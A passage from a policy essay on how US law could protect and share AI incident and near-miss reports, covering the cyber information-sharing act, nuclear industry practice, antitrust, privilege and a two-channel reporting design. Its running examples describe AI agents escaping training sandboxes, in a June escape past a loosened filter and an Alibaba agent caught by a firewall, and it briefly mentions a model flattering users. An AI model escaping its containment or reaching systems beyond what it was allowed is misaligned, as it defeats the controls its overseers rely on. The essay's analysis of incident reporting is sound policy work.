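| The June escape | Doubtful, because the agent used a public form | Doubtful, because the agent was trying to fill in forms, not to defeat a security measure |
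| The March near miss | Not covered, because the filter worked and nothing was actually in jeopardy | Arguable if the agent tried to get around the filter |
| OpenAI's update makes GPT-4o flatter users | Not covered | Not covered |

In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange warnings, said he could make a good argument that the 2015 act's definitions cover much of what AI requires. He still wants Congress to update them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the act does not specifically address AI. A company's lawyers need more certainty than this before they release an account of its failures, so for now a developer could not safely rely on either act when sharing a near miss like the one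 in March.

### What happened when protection lapsed

The 2015 act has also been unreliable protection because Congress keeps letting it expire. According to Bureaucracy Times, it lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Congress then extended it to 30 September, and a temporary funding law moved its expiry to 11 December 2026.

MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the defence bill the House of Representatives passed would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, has blocked a long extension. He wants the extension to include a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

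The lapses are a rough test of whether companies need legal protection to share information. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, warned during the first lapse that sharing might decline. A year later Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", although the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share. The 35 business associations that want a long extension say the speed of sharing depends on legal certainty, but they have an interest in keeping the protection.

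Daniel's observation is some evidence that established sharing can survive without a statute. But the lapses were short, and the companies he works with already had agreements and habits of cooperation. They could also hope that Congress would protect them retroactively. Jacqueline Brown, a lawyer at Wiley Rein, described the early 2026 extension as retroactive to the original expiry date. AI developers have much less experience sharing incident analyses, so they resemble the new organisations that Daniel thinks may have held back. Bureaucracy Times reports that experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, also thought uncertainty over liability was a major reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools.

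### How nuclear operators share their failures

American nuclear operators have privately shared information about failures for decades. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they recovered in time. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. Nobody had warned the operators there about Davis-Besse. They made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

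Later that year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its staff inspect plants, grade them and send operators confidential reports on what has gone wrong at other plants. The institute can't fine anyone, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's mutual insurer requires operators to belong.

The institute also gave reports to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on condition that the agency not release them. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The full D.C. Circuit ruled 7–4 for the NRC in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). It held that commercial information a company voluntarily gives the government is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. Information that an agency compelled a company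 to provide had to meet a stricter test.

The campaigners objected that the regulator could have demanded the reports. In their view, an agency and an industry could avoid public scrutiny by agreeing that reports were voluntary. The majority answered that the Freedom of Information Act does not oblige an agency to collect information in the way that maximizes public disclosure. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented, objecting that companies could make a type of information confidential by habitually withholding it, without any court asking whether disclosure would do harm.

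Compelled reports have been easier to withhold since *Argus Leader*, the 2019 ruling that removed the need to prove competitive harm. A developer that voluntarily sent NIST an account of the March near miss would have a good argument against a journalist's request for it, but that argument would not help against a plaintiff who sought the developer's own copy.

Secrecy also prevents people who live near a plant from knowing how the institute grades it, or whether its criticism has any effect. In 1987 the regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute had privately criticised the plant for years, but its pressure helped to force out the utility's top managers only after the shutdown. However, operators must also report many events directly to the regulator, which publishes those reports, so the institute's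 confidential system adds to public reporting rather than replacing it.

Nuclear operators also risked less by being candid than AI developers would. In 1979 most utilities had regional monopolies, so they did not lose customers to the companies that read about their failures. They also feared that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. AI developers may have a similar fear after the incidents of 2026, but they compete with each other for customers, engineers and investors.

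### Private channels for AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum is AI's nearest equivalent to the nuclear institute, though it does much less. Developers use it to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Its members signed their voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's brief of May 2026, six companies take part, including Amazon and Microsoft.

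A company that receives this information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving its tests, preparing for incidents or repairing its own systems. The agreement can stop Meta from using Anthropic's information to design a product, but because it is only a contract, a judge can still order Meta to hand that information to a plaintiff.

The agreement would cover only some of the lessons from the June escape. A developer might report the agent's persistence in looking for live websites as a worrying capability, because the Forum lists model autonomy as an example of one. The forgotten filter setting may not be covered, because it looks more like ordinary bad management than a flaw in a model, though other companies could just as easily make the same mistake.

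In its brief, the Forum argues that voluntary channels are generally better than mandatory reporting for near misses and other early warnings. If a law required companies to report every anomaly, the important reports could get lost among the trivial ones. The Forum also fears that companies would share less with one another if doing so triggered a duty to report to a regulator. It wants deadlines that leave time for a proper root-cause analysis.

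These are reasonable concerns, but the Forum represents companies that new reporting laws would bind. Its brief says the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no figures and describes no cases, so outsiders can't judge how well the channel works. Companies can voluntarily share only what they have recorded, so they would not have shared the March near miss.

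A working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance has proposed a wider channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, in a draft published by the Linux Foundation. Participating organisations would run the exchange, while governments and standards bodies could only observe. Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who described his report to NASA, criticises the exchange's design in CircleID. He proposes that it keep individual reports confidential but publish their lessons by default. Under his proposal, a company could point out errors and specific dangers before publication, but it would not be the sole judge of whether publication was safe.

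The exchange would have no legal safe harbour, a rule that protects companies if they follow certain steps. Its members could promise one another confidentiality, but a private organisation cannot grant immunity, create a privilege or stop a regulator from using a report. When a reader asked what the exchange could offer instead of the limited immunity pilots receive, Accascina replied that it would at least provide a common system of record.

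That could still be useful for failures that companies are willing to disclose. The same reader described an agent that escaped during training at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. A firewall caught it, and the training team suspected an ordinary security incident until they matched the firewall's records with the training records and identified their own agent. According to the reader, Alibaba published this as an anecdote in a long research paper, and the press did not notice for months. Because Alibaba was willing to publish the story, a place where other developers could find it was needed more than legal protection.

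### Why antitrust law worries developers

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging a technical account of a failure will usually be lawful because it does not raise prices or limit what companies sell. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

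But a candid root-cause analysis can contain more sensitive details. If the June analysis explains that the team loosened the filter to finish a product by September, a rival that reads it learns the launch date. The developer can avoid most of this risk by removing dates, prices and customers' names, but this takes time, and lawyers may disagree about what to remove. Lawyers have reason to be cautious because people who win private antitrust suits can recover three times their losses.

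Agreeing on a response is riskier than exchanging information. If five developers agreed not to release new agents until all of them had better filters, they would be limiting competition, and a good motive might not be a legal defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety.

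Regulators have good reason to police such agreements. In the 1950s, American car manufacturers agreed to share patents on pollution controls. The Justice Department sued them in 1969, alleging that they had used the arrangement to delay installing the equipment, and the companies settled before trial. AI developers could likewise agree that none of them will adopt a safeguard until all are ready, and describe this as coordination on safety.

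In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced S. 5105, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. PolicyRisk summarises it as a conditional antitrust exemption. Companies could share information about defined AI security risks and coordinate limited delays or restrictions to reduce them. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing and accept limits on how they used the information. Courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or made the security risks worse. These conditions would make it harder to repeat what the car manufacturers allegedly did.

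The bill mainly targets distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In a press release from the same office (2026), a supporter from the campaign group Encode AI also mentions "a serious loss of control" as a threat that developers need to discuss. A developer whose carelessness let an agent escape would still have to check that the incident fell within the bill's definition of a security risk. Like the other AI bills, S. 5105 will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

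### Sharing privileged analysis with a competitor

An antitrust exemption would not by itself preserve attorney-client privilege. If the developer's lawyers commissioned the root-cause analysis, sending it to a rival would normally waive the privilege. The common-interest doctrine is an exception for parties that share a legal interest, such as two companies defending the same lawsuit, but it can only preserve a privilege that already exists.

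New York's highest court interpreted the doctrine narrowly in *Ambac Assurance Corp. v. Countrywide Home Loans* (2016). Bank of America and Countrywide had shared legal advice while preparing to merge. The court held that the doctrine did not apply because the companies had not shared the advice in connection with a pending or reasonably expected lawsuit. Some federal courts don't require a lawsuit but still require a common legal interest. In *Pacific Pictures*, the Superman case, the Ninth Circuit said that wanting the same outcome in a legal matter was not enough.

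Two AI developers that both want to stop their agents from escaping share an interest in safety, and perhaps in the industry's reputation, but courts would probably not treat either as a legal interest. If the claimant later sued both companies over a tool they had built together, their lawyers could exchange analyses under the doctrine, but any warning would come too late to protect her.

Work-product protection may survive sharing with a rival, because the rival is not necessarily an opponent in the lawsuit. But the rival might later sue the developer, or pass the analysis to someone who would. As with a report to NIST, sharing the engineers' version is safest. The claimant could then subpoena the rival's copy as well as the developer's, which matters most if the developer has lost its own.

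The company that receives a warning also takes on a risk. Suppose its engineers read that a loosened filter let another developer's agent reach a live website. If the company's own agent then escapes in the same way, a plaintiff can use the warning to prove that the company knew of the danger, just as the claimant in the invented case can use the March message. The 2015 act does not create a duty to act on an indicator, but it leaves in place existing duties under ordinary negligence law. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer not to read other companies' near-miss reports unless it has enough engineers to check its own systems for the same faults.

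## Combining protection with accountability

A law that protected near-miss reports could make developers more willing to write and read them, but it could also keep the claimant in the invented case from learning why she lost her benefits. Several researchers have proposed ways to combine protection with accountability for AI, but most of their proposals leave the legal rules vague.

### The case against protection

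The developer holds most of the evidence about its own agent. If the law protects the developer's root-cause analysis from disclosure, a claimant can still obtain the logs and hire an expert to interpret them. But if the expert costs $50,000 and she lost $2,000 in benefits, few lawyers would take the case. The protection could therefore end her claim even though the law lets her obtain every fact.

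If Congress passed a version of the Patient Safety Act for AI, a developer could also tell its engineers to discuss failures only on the protected form. An engineer who would otherwise have written "we saw this in March" to a colleague would write it on the form, and no unprotected original would exist.

The body that receives the reports may also grow too close to the companies, because it needs their engineers to explain the reports and their goodwill to keep receiving them. Wei and Heim warn that an AI agency that copied the FAA's collaborative relationship with airlines could raise concerns about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's reporting programmes, but they hardly exist in the AI industry.

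Finally, protection may reward companies for investigating their failures, which they already owe the public as part of being careful. In the earlier worked example, 60 of 100 developers would have written an analysis even without a privilege, and the privilege cost the people suing them an expected $180 million.

### The developers' reply

Developers can answer that a claimant loses nothing if the company would never have written the document without protection, and that openness puts the most candid company at a disadvantage. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), some of whose authors worked at Google DeepMind, lists legal liability among the reasons developers may withhold information, along with trade secrets, reputation and the fear that competitors will not take part. It also warns that a duty to disclose safety test results may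 deter some developers from testing rigorously. Even critics of the industry's secrecy accept part of this argument. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues for much broader reporting duties, partly because companies that volunteer information now face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less.

Developers lack evidence that companies with protection record more about incidents and repeat fewer failures, and the state privileges for environmental audits had no visible effect of that kind. Nor do critics have evidence that claimants lose cases they should win because the only proof is in a protected file. Outsiders cannot check either claim while the files stay secret, so legislators could introduce protection for a trial period and let a government auditor read a sample of the files.

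Reporting to an enforcer may prevent harm. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. A law that kept every report from enforcers could therefore reduce safety as well as compensation.

### Open facts, protected analysis and lost protection

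The most common compromise is to disclose the facts and protect the analysis. But some findings, such as the one about the forgotten filter, are both fact and analysis, so a judge might have to go through the analysis line by line to decide what to disclose.

A law could avoid this by listing facts that the company must state in a separate document. Arnold and Llerena's questions about the Hugging Face attack are a good starting point: how long the company took to detect the event, whether it had seen similar incidents before, how soon it told those affected, and whether it had secured the test environment adequately. The last question calls for a judgement, so the document should instead state what each safeguard's settings were and when they last changed.

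The case for removing a report's protection is clear if the company falsified the report or used it to conceal a crime, but less clear if the company only reported late. A deadline stops a company from waiting to see whether anyone sues before it claims protection, but a company that has missed the deadline and lost all protection no longer has that incentive to report.

The date when the reporting period starts also matters. Anthropic found the false Philadelphia tip 72 days after its model sent it. If protection had required a report within 30 days of the event, Anthropic would have had a reason not to report it. If the period started only on discovery, a company could avoid the deadline by never searching its transcripts. The FAA's rule for pilots addresses both problems by starting the period when the pilot knew or should have known of the event, though someone would have to decide how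 often a developer should search. The penalty for a late report should fall on the company, because an engineer may have given her account on time to a manager who did nothing with it.

### Who should hold the reports

NASA earned pilots' trust partly because it could not punish them. Wei and Heim found that agencies without enforcement powers generally run systems meant for learning, while regulators run those meant for accountability. They add that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that could make it look bad. But a custodian without enforcement powers cannot compel a company to hand over a missing log, and the regulator may never hear about a pattern it could have stopped.

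NIST is the usual candidate for AI. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that NIST run a voluntary reporting hub for $10 million to $25 million a year. NIST does not enforce rules, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which could fine developers under the Moran bill. The hub's staff could share reports with the department's leaders, and might share them with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. Companies might therefore see less difference between NIST and an enforcer than pilots see between NASA and the FAA.

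A single custodian also creates a security risk. Experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned about data leaks and attacks on the reporting system itself, and a file of every developer's weaknesses would be valuable to attackers.

### What victims and courts should receive

The claimant cannot sue, or even correct her benefits record, if she does not know that an AI agent used her identity number. Telling her takes little effort. The objection is that a duty to notify adds to the burden of discovering an incident, so developers may search less. Developers may also not know whom to tell. In the hypothetical case, the agent made up the number, and the company could not have known whose it was. But the company could tell the benefits office, which could then tell her.

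A judge could also let a claimant see the analysis if she shows that she cannot prove her case without it, much as judges can already do with work product. But an engineer would then have to decide what to write without knowing whether a judge will later disclose it. In *Upjohn* the U.S. Supreme Court called an uncertain privilege "little better than no privilege at all". In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) it refused, for much the same reason, to let judges weigh the need for evidence against the confidentiality of psychotherapy.

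A narrower exception would give the claimant a fact instead of the document. In American criminal cases, a judge can let the government replace a classified document with a statement admitting the relevant facts. A judge could likewise read the root-cause analysis in private and order the developer to admit that its filter had stopped an agent in March, while keeping the engineers' opinions out of court.

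Protection could also expire. Once the deadline for suing over an incident has passed, the analysis can no longer affect a lawsuit over it, and details of a five-year-old model are unlikely to help a competitor much. But newer systems may have the same weakness, so the analysis could still help attackers or people who sue over later incidents. The risk of attacks is a good reason to remove some technical details before release. Secrecy is harder to justify as a way to prevent lawsuits, because a company that leaves a known weakness unfixed for five years does not deserve much protection.

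### Publishing lessons and checking repairs

Published lessons give the public something in return for the secrecy. They also put other developers on notice of the danger, which gives them a reason to act. But readers may guess which company had the problem. Kolt and colleagues would remove names from what competitors and outside experts receive but let trusted government bodies see them.

Investigating an incident prevents little if the company does not fix the problems it finds. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes involving a government agency in changing a developer's safety procedures after an incident. This would make it harder for a company to ignore its own findings, but engineers may recommend fewer changes if the company must carry out every one. An outside inspector could instead check whether the company had removed the cause of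 the incident, by whatever means, and report only that result to the regulator.

### How the AI proposals compare

Wei and Heim, of RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggest that policymakers may need separate systems for learning and accountability. They note that experts agree companies should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reporting, along with an independent agency to investigate incidents.

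| Proposal | Must companies report? | Who receives reports | Protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Heim | Perhaps for severe harm, with voluntary reports for the rest | A regulator for accountability and another body for learning | No punishment for reporting near misses | Sets out options instead of one design |
| Croxton and colleagues | No | NIST | Confidential identity and limited access to sensitive details | No bar on use in court or enforcement |
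| Kolt and colleagues | Either approach | Government, contributing developers and outside experts | Names removed for developers and experts; a liability safe harbour under a mandatory scheme | Unclear what the safe harbour covers |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Leave the scope open | Compare existing authorities and databases | Concentrate on what reports should contain | Do not settle what reports are for |
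| Arnold and Llerena | Yes, at a lower threshold than current state laws | Government agencies, which could share reports | Confidentiality, with an option to anonymise and combine reports | Do not address use in court |

Kolt and colleagues propose the strongest legal protection in the table, but also the hardest to interpret. Their safe harbour would cover liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". That could mean only lawsuits over reporting, or it could also cover lawsuits over the incident that the report revealed. The broader reading would give companies immunity for their conduct in the incident. To discourage abuse, Kolt and colleagues would punish negligent or deliberate misreporting and share reports only with developers that contribute their own. They also suggest that developers could pay upfront and get the money back gradually if they take part in good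 faith.

Other work is less specific. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protections or regulatory "good faith" credits for companies that disclose near misses, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists safe harbours as a subject for research. Croxton, Kolt, Arnold and their co-authors do not say when secrecy would end, or whether a judge could let an injured person see a report.

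### A design with two channels

The following design illustrates one way a legislature could fill these gaps. Facts would go to an enforcer and analysis to a separate custodian. The time periods are suggestions.

After any incident that affects people or systems outside the company, the developer would send the enforcer a short notice within 72 hours and a full factual report within 30 days. Nobody could use an honest mistake in the notice against the company if the full report corrected it. The report would have to state:

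- what the system did, when, and whom it affected;
- the settings of each safeguard that failed, and any changes to them in the previous six months;
- earlier events of the same kind, including near misses;
- any decision to continue after a warning, with the role of the person who made it;
- when the company told those affected.

The enforcer could use this report to impose penalties, and claimants could use it in court. The company would sign it, because American companies, unlike individuals, have no constitutional right against self-incrimination. It would have to keep the underlying logs and messages for at least two years. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short to recognise an attack that builds up slowly.

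Developers would submit near-miss reports to the protected channel within 10 days of when they knew or should have known about the near miss, and root-cause analyses within 60 days. Filing would be mandatory, because voluntary schemes can draw few participants. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of some 800 American railroads joined the voluntary scheme modelled on NASA's. Pustozerova and colleagues cite EU aviation law as evidence that a duty to report is compatible with a promise not to punish.

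The custodian would have to limit what it asks for. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses can be 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, if developers had 50 harmful incidents in a year, they would also have up to 15,000 near misses, which is fewer than the number of reports NASA now receives in two months. But software may block an agent thousands of times a day, so developers should report each distinct cause once, with the number of events.

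Nobody could obtain these files through discovery or a public-records request, or use them in court or for enforcement. A company that falsified a file or used it to conceal a crime would lose this protection. A company that filed late would lose only the bar on enforcement, and its engineers would still be protected from dismissal for reporting honest mistakes. The custodian would publish short lessons and give contributing developers more detailed versions without names. An inspector would check repairs. Protection for the files would expire after five years.

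In the invented case, the five documents would fare as follows:

| Document | Claimant | Enforcer | Custodian | Other developers and the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | Yes, as evidence, with other people's data removed | Yes, including for penalties | Yes, to check the analysis | No |
| March message | Yes, as evidence of notice | Yes, including for penalties | If the company files a copy, but the original stays open | Only the lesson of the near miss |
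| Timeline | Yes, as evidence | Yes, including for penalties | Yes, to compare incidents | Only a summary without names |
| Root-cause analysis | No, but a judge may order a statement of facts that only the analysis records | No, except for crime or falsification; it learns whether the repair is complete | Yes, to find patterns and write lessons | Lessons now, and the analysis after five years without sensitive details |
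| Memo to counsel | No, unless privilege is lost | No, unless privilege is lost | No | No |

The claimant would be better off than under the patient safety act because she could begin with the company's signed account of the filter and the March near miss, and she might not need the $50,000 expert. The developer would give up the chance to obscure those facts, but its engineers could write and share a candid analysis without sending it through lawyers. The founder of the AI Incident Database argued in June 2026 that AI safety data collection will probably remain stalled unless companies better integrate their legal and engineering departments. Under this design, both departments would at least have the same instructions about what to write in each record.

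### A known defect labelled a near miss

Suppose the developer files the March event on 30 March. It knows that its agents search for the live website whenever a practice page fails to load, but it neither retrains them nor adds a second barrier. The filter stops another agent on 2 May. The developer files this as a new near miss with a different description, and both records stay hidden from the enforcer. Later that month the team loosens the filter, and in June the agent escapes.

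The factual report would reveal both earlier events, so the label would not help the company after the escape. But the claimant would already have lost her benefits, so the design needs a time limit on repairs. If the company had not repaired the cause and it produced another near miss more than 30 days after the first filing, the company would have to send the enforcer a factual report. This rule would have required a report on 2 May, more than five weeks before the escape.

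A company could evade this rule by describing the cause differently each time. Wei and Heim report that car manufacturers facing vague disclosure rules denied that defects existed or were related to safety, and that one later recalled vehicles for the defects investigators had identified. The custodian would have to compare the action logs and decide for itself whether two events had the same cause. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open question when repeated failures count as one incident, so the custodian's decisions could be disputed.

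*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* describes another possible safeguard. A developer would have to make a "national security case" before releasing a system, and an event that weakened any of the case's claims would count as an incident. If the developer had claimed that its agents stay within their assigned websites, the March event would be reportable whatever the developer called it. But the proposal covers only released systems, and the agent in the invented example was still in training. A developer could also make its claims too vague for any event to weaken.

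### An analysis that holds the only proof of notice

Now suppose the March log is deleted on schedule and nobody sends the March message. The engineer mentions the near miss only to the colleagues writing the root-cause analysis, and they include it. The company leaves it out of the factual report. The claimant doesn't suspect there was a near miss, so she doesn't ask a judge to look for it.

The custodian would receive the analysis and could compare it with the factual report. If it found the missing event, it could give the company 10 days to correct the report. If the company refused, the omission would count as falsification, and the custodian would send the relevant passage to the enforcer. This would make the custodian less separate from the enforcer than NASA is from the FAA, and some engineers would trust it less. But without this comparison, a company could use the protected file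 to hide the evidence that the factual report is meant to reveal.

Evidence of what a manager was thinking is harder to handle. Suppose a vice-president tells investigators that he understood the danger in March and decided to wait until after the product launch. A claimant could use this to seek punitive damages. The factual report would have to say that a vice-president chose to continue after a warning, but not what he thought about the risk. A judge could order the company to admit what he thought as well, but the next vice-president would then be less open with investigators.

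The design favours candour here, so some claimants would lose punitive damages. The loss is easier to accept because the report would at least identify the decision, and the claimant's lawyers could then question the vice-president under oath about what he knew. If he lied, the protected file would contain evidence of a crime.

### An incident that injures people abroad

Suppose a released version of the agent changes medication records at a German hospital, and several patients are injured. American law could require the developer to report the incident and notify the hospital as quickly as it would if the hospital were American, which existing rules do not guarantee. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach of the Australian health portal to the EU's AI Office, and suggests this may be partly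 because the scope of the EU's reporting duty is uncertain.

The American enforcer could share the factual report with its German counterpart. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act also lets European authorities exchange confidential information with other countries that agree to protect it. Sharing the root-cause analysis would be harder, because an American privilege would not bind a German court in a product liability case or the EU's AI Office.

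Congress could forbid developers to give protected files to foreign courts, but other countries would have little reason to respect such a ban. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a similar French law did not stop American judges from ordering French companies to produce evidence. A ban would mainly force developers to violate either U.S. law or the foreign court's order.

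Congress could more usefully provide that a developer keeps its American protection when it gives the analysis to a foreign court or regulator that requires it. The German patients could then use the analysis in Germany, while people injured by the same fault in the United States could not. That difference is hard to defend as fair, and the rule would weaken the protection for engineers, who cannot know when they write an analysis where the fault's first victims will live. Until countries agree to recognise each other's protections, a developer that operates worldwide cannot honestly promise its engineers that no court will read what they write.
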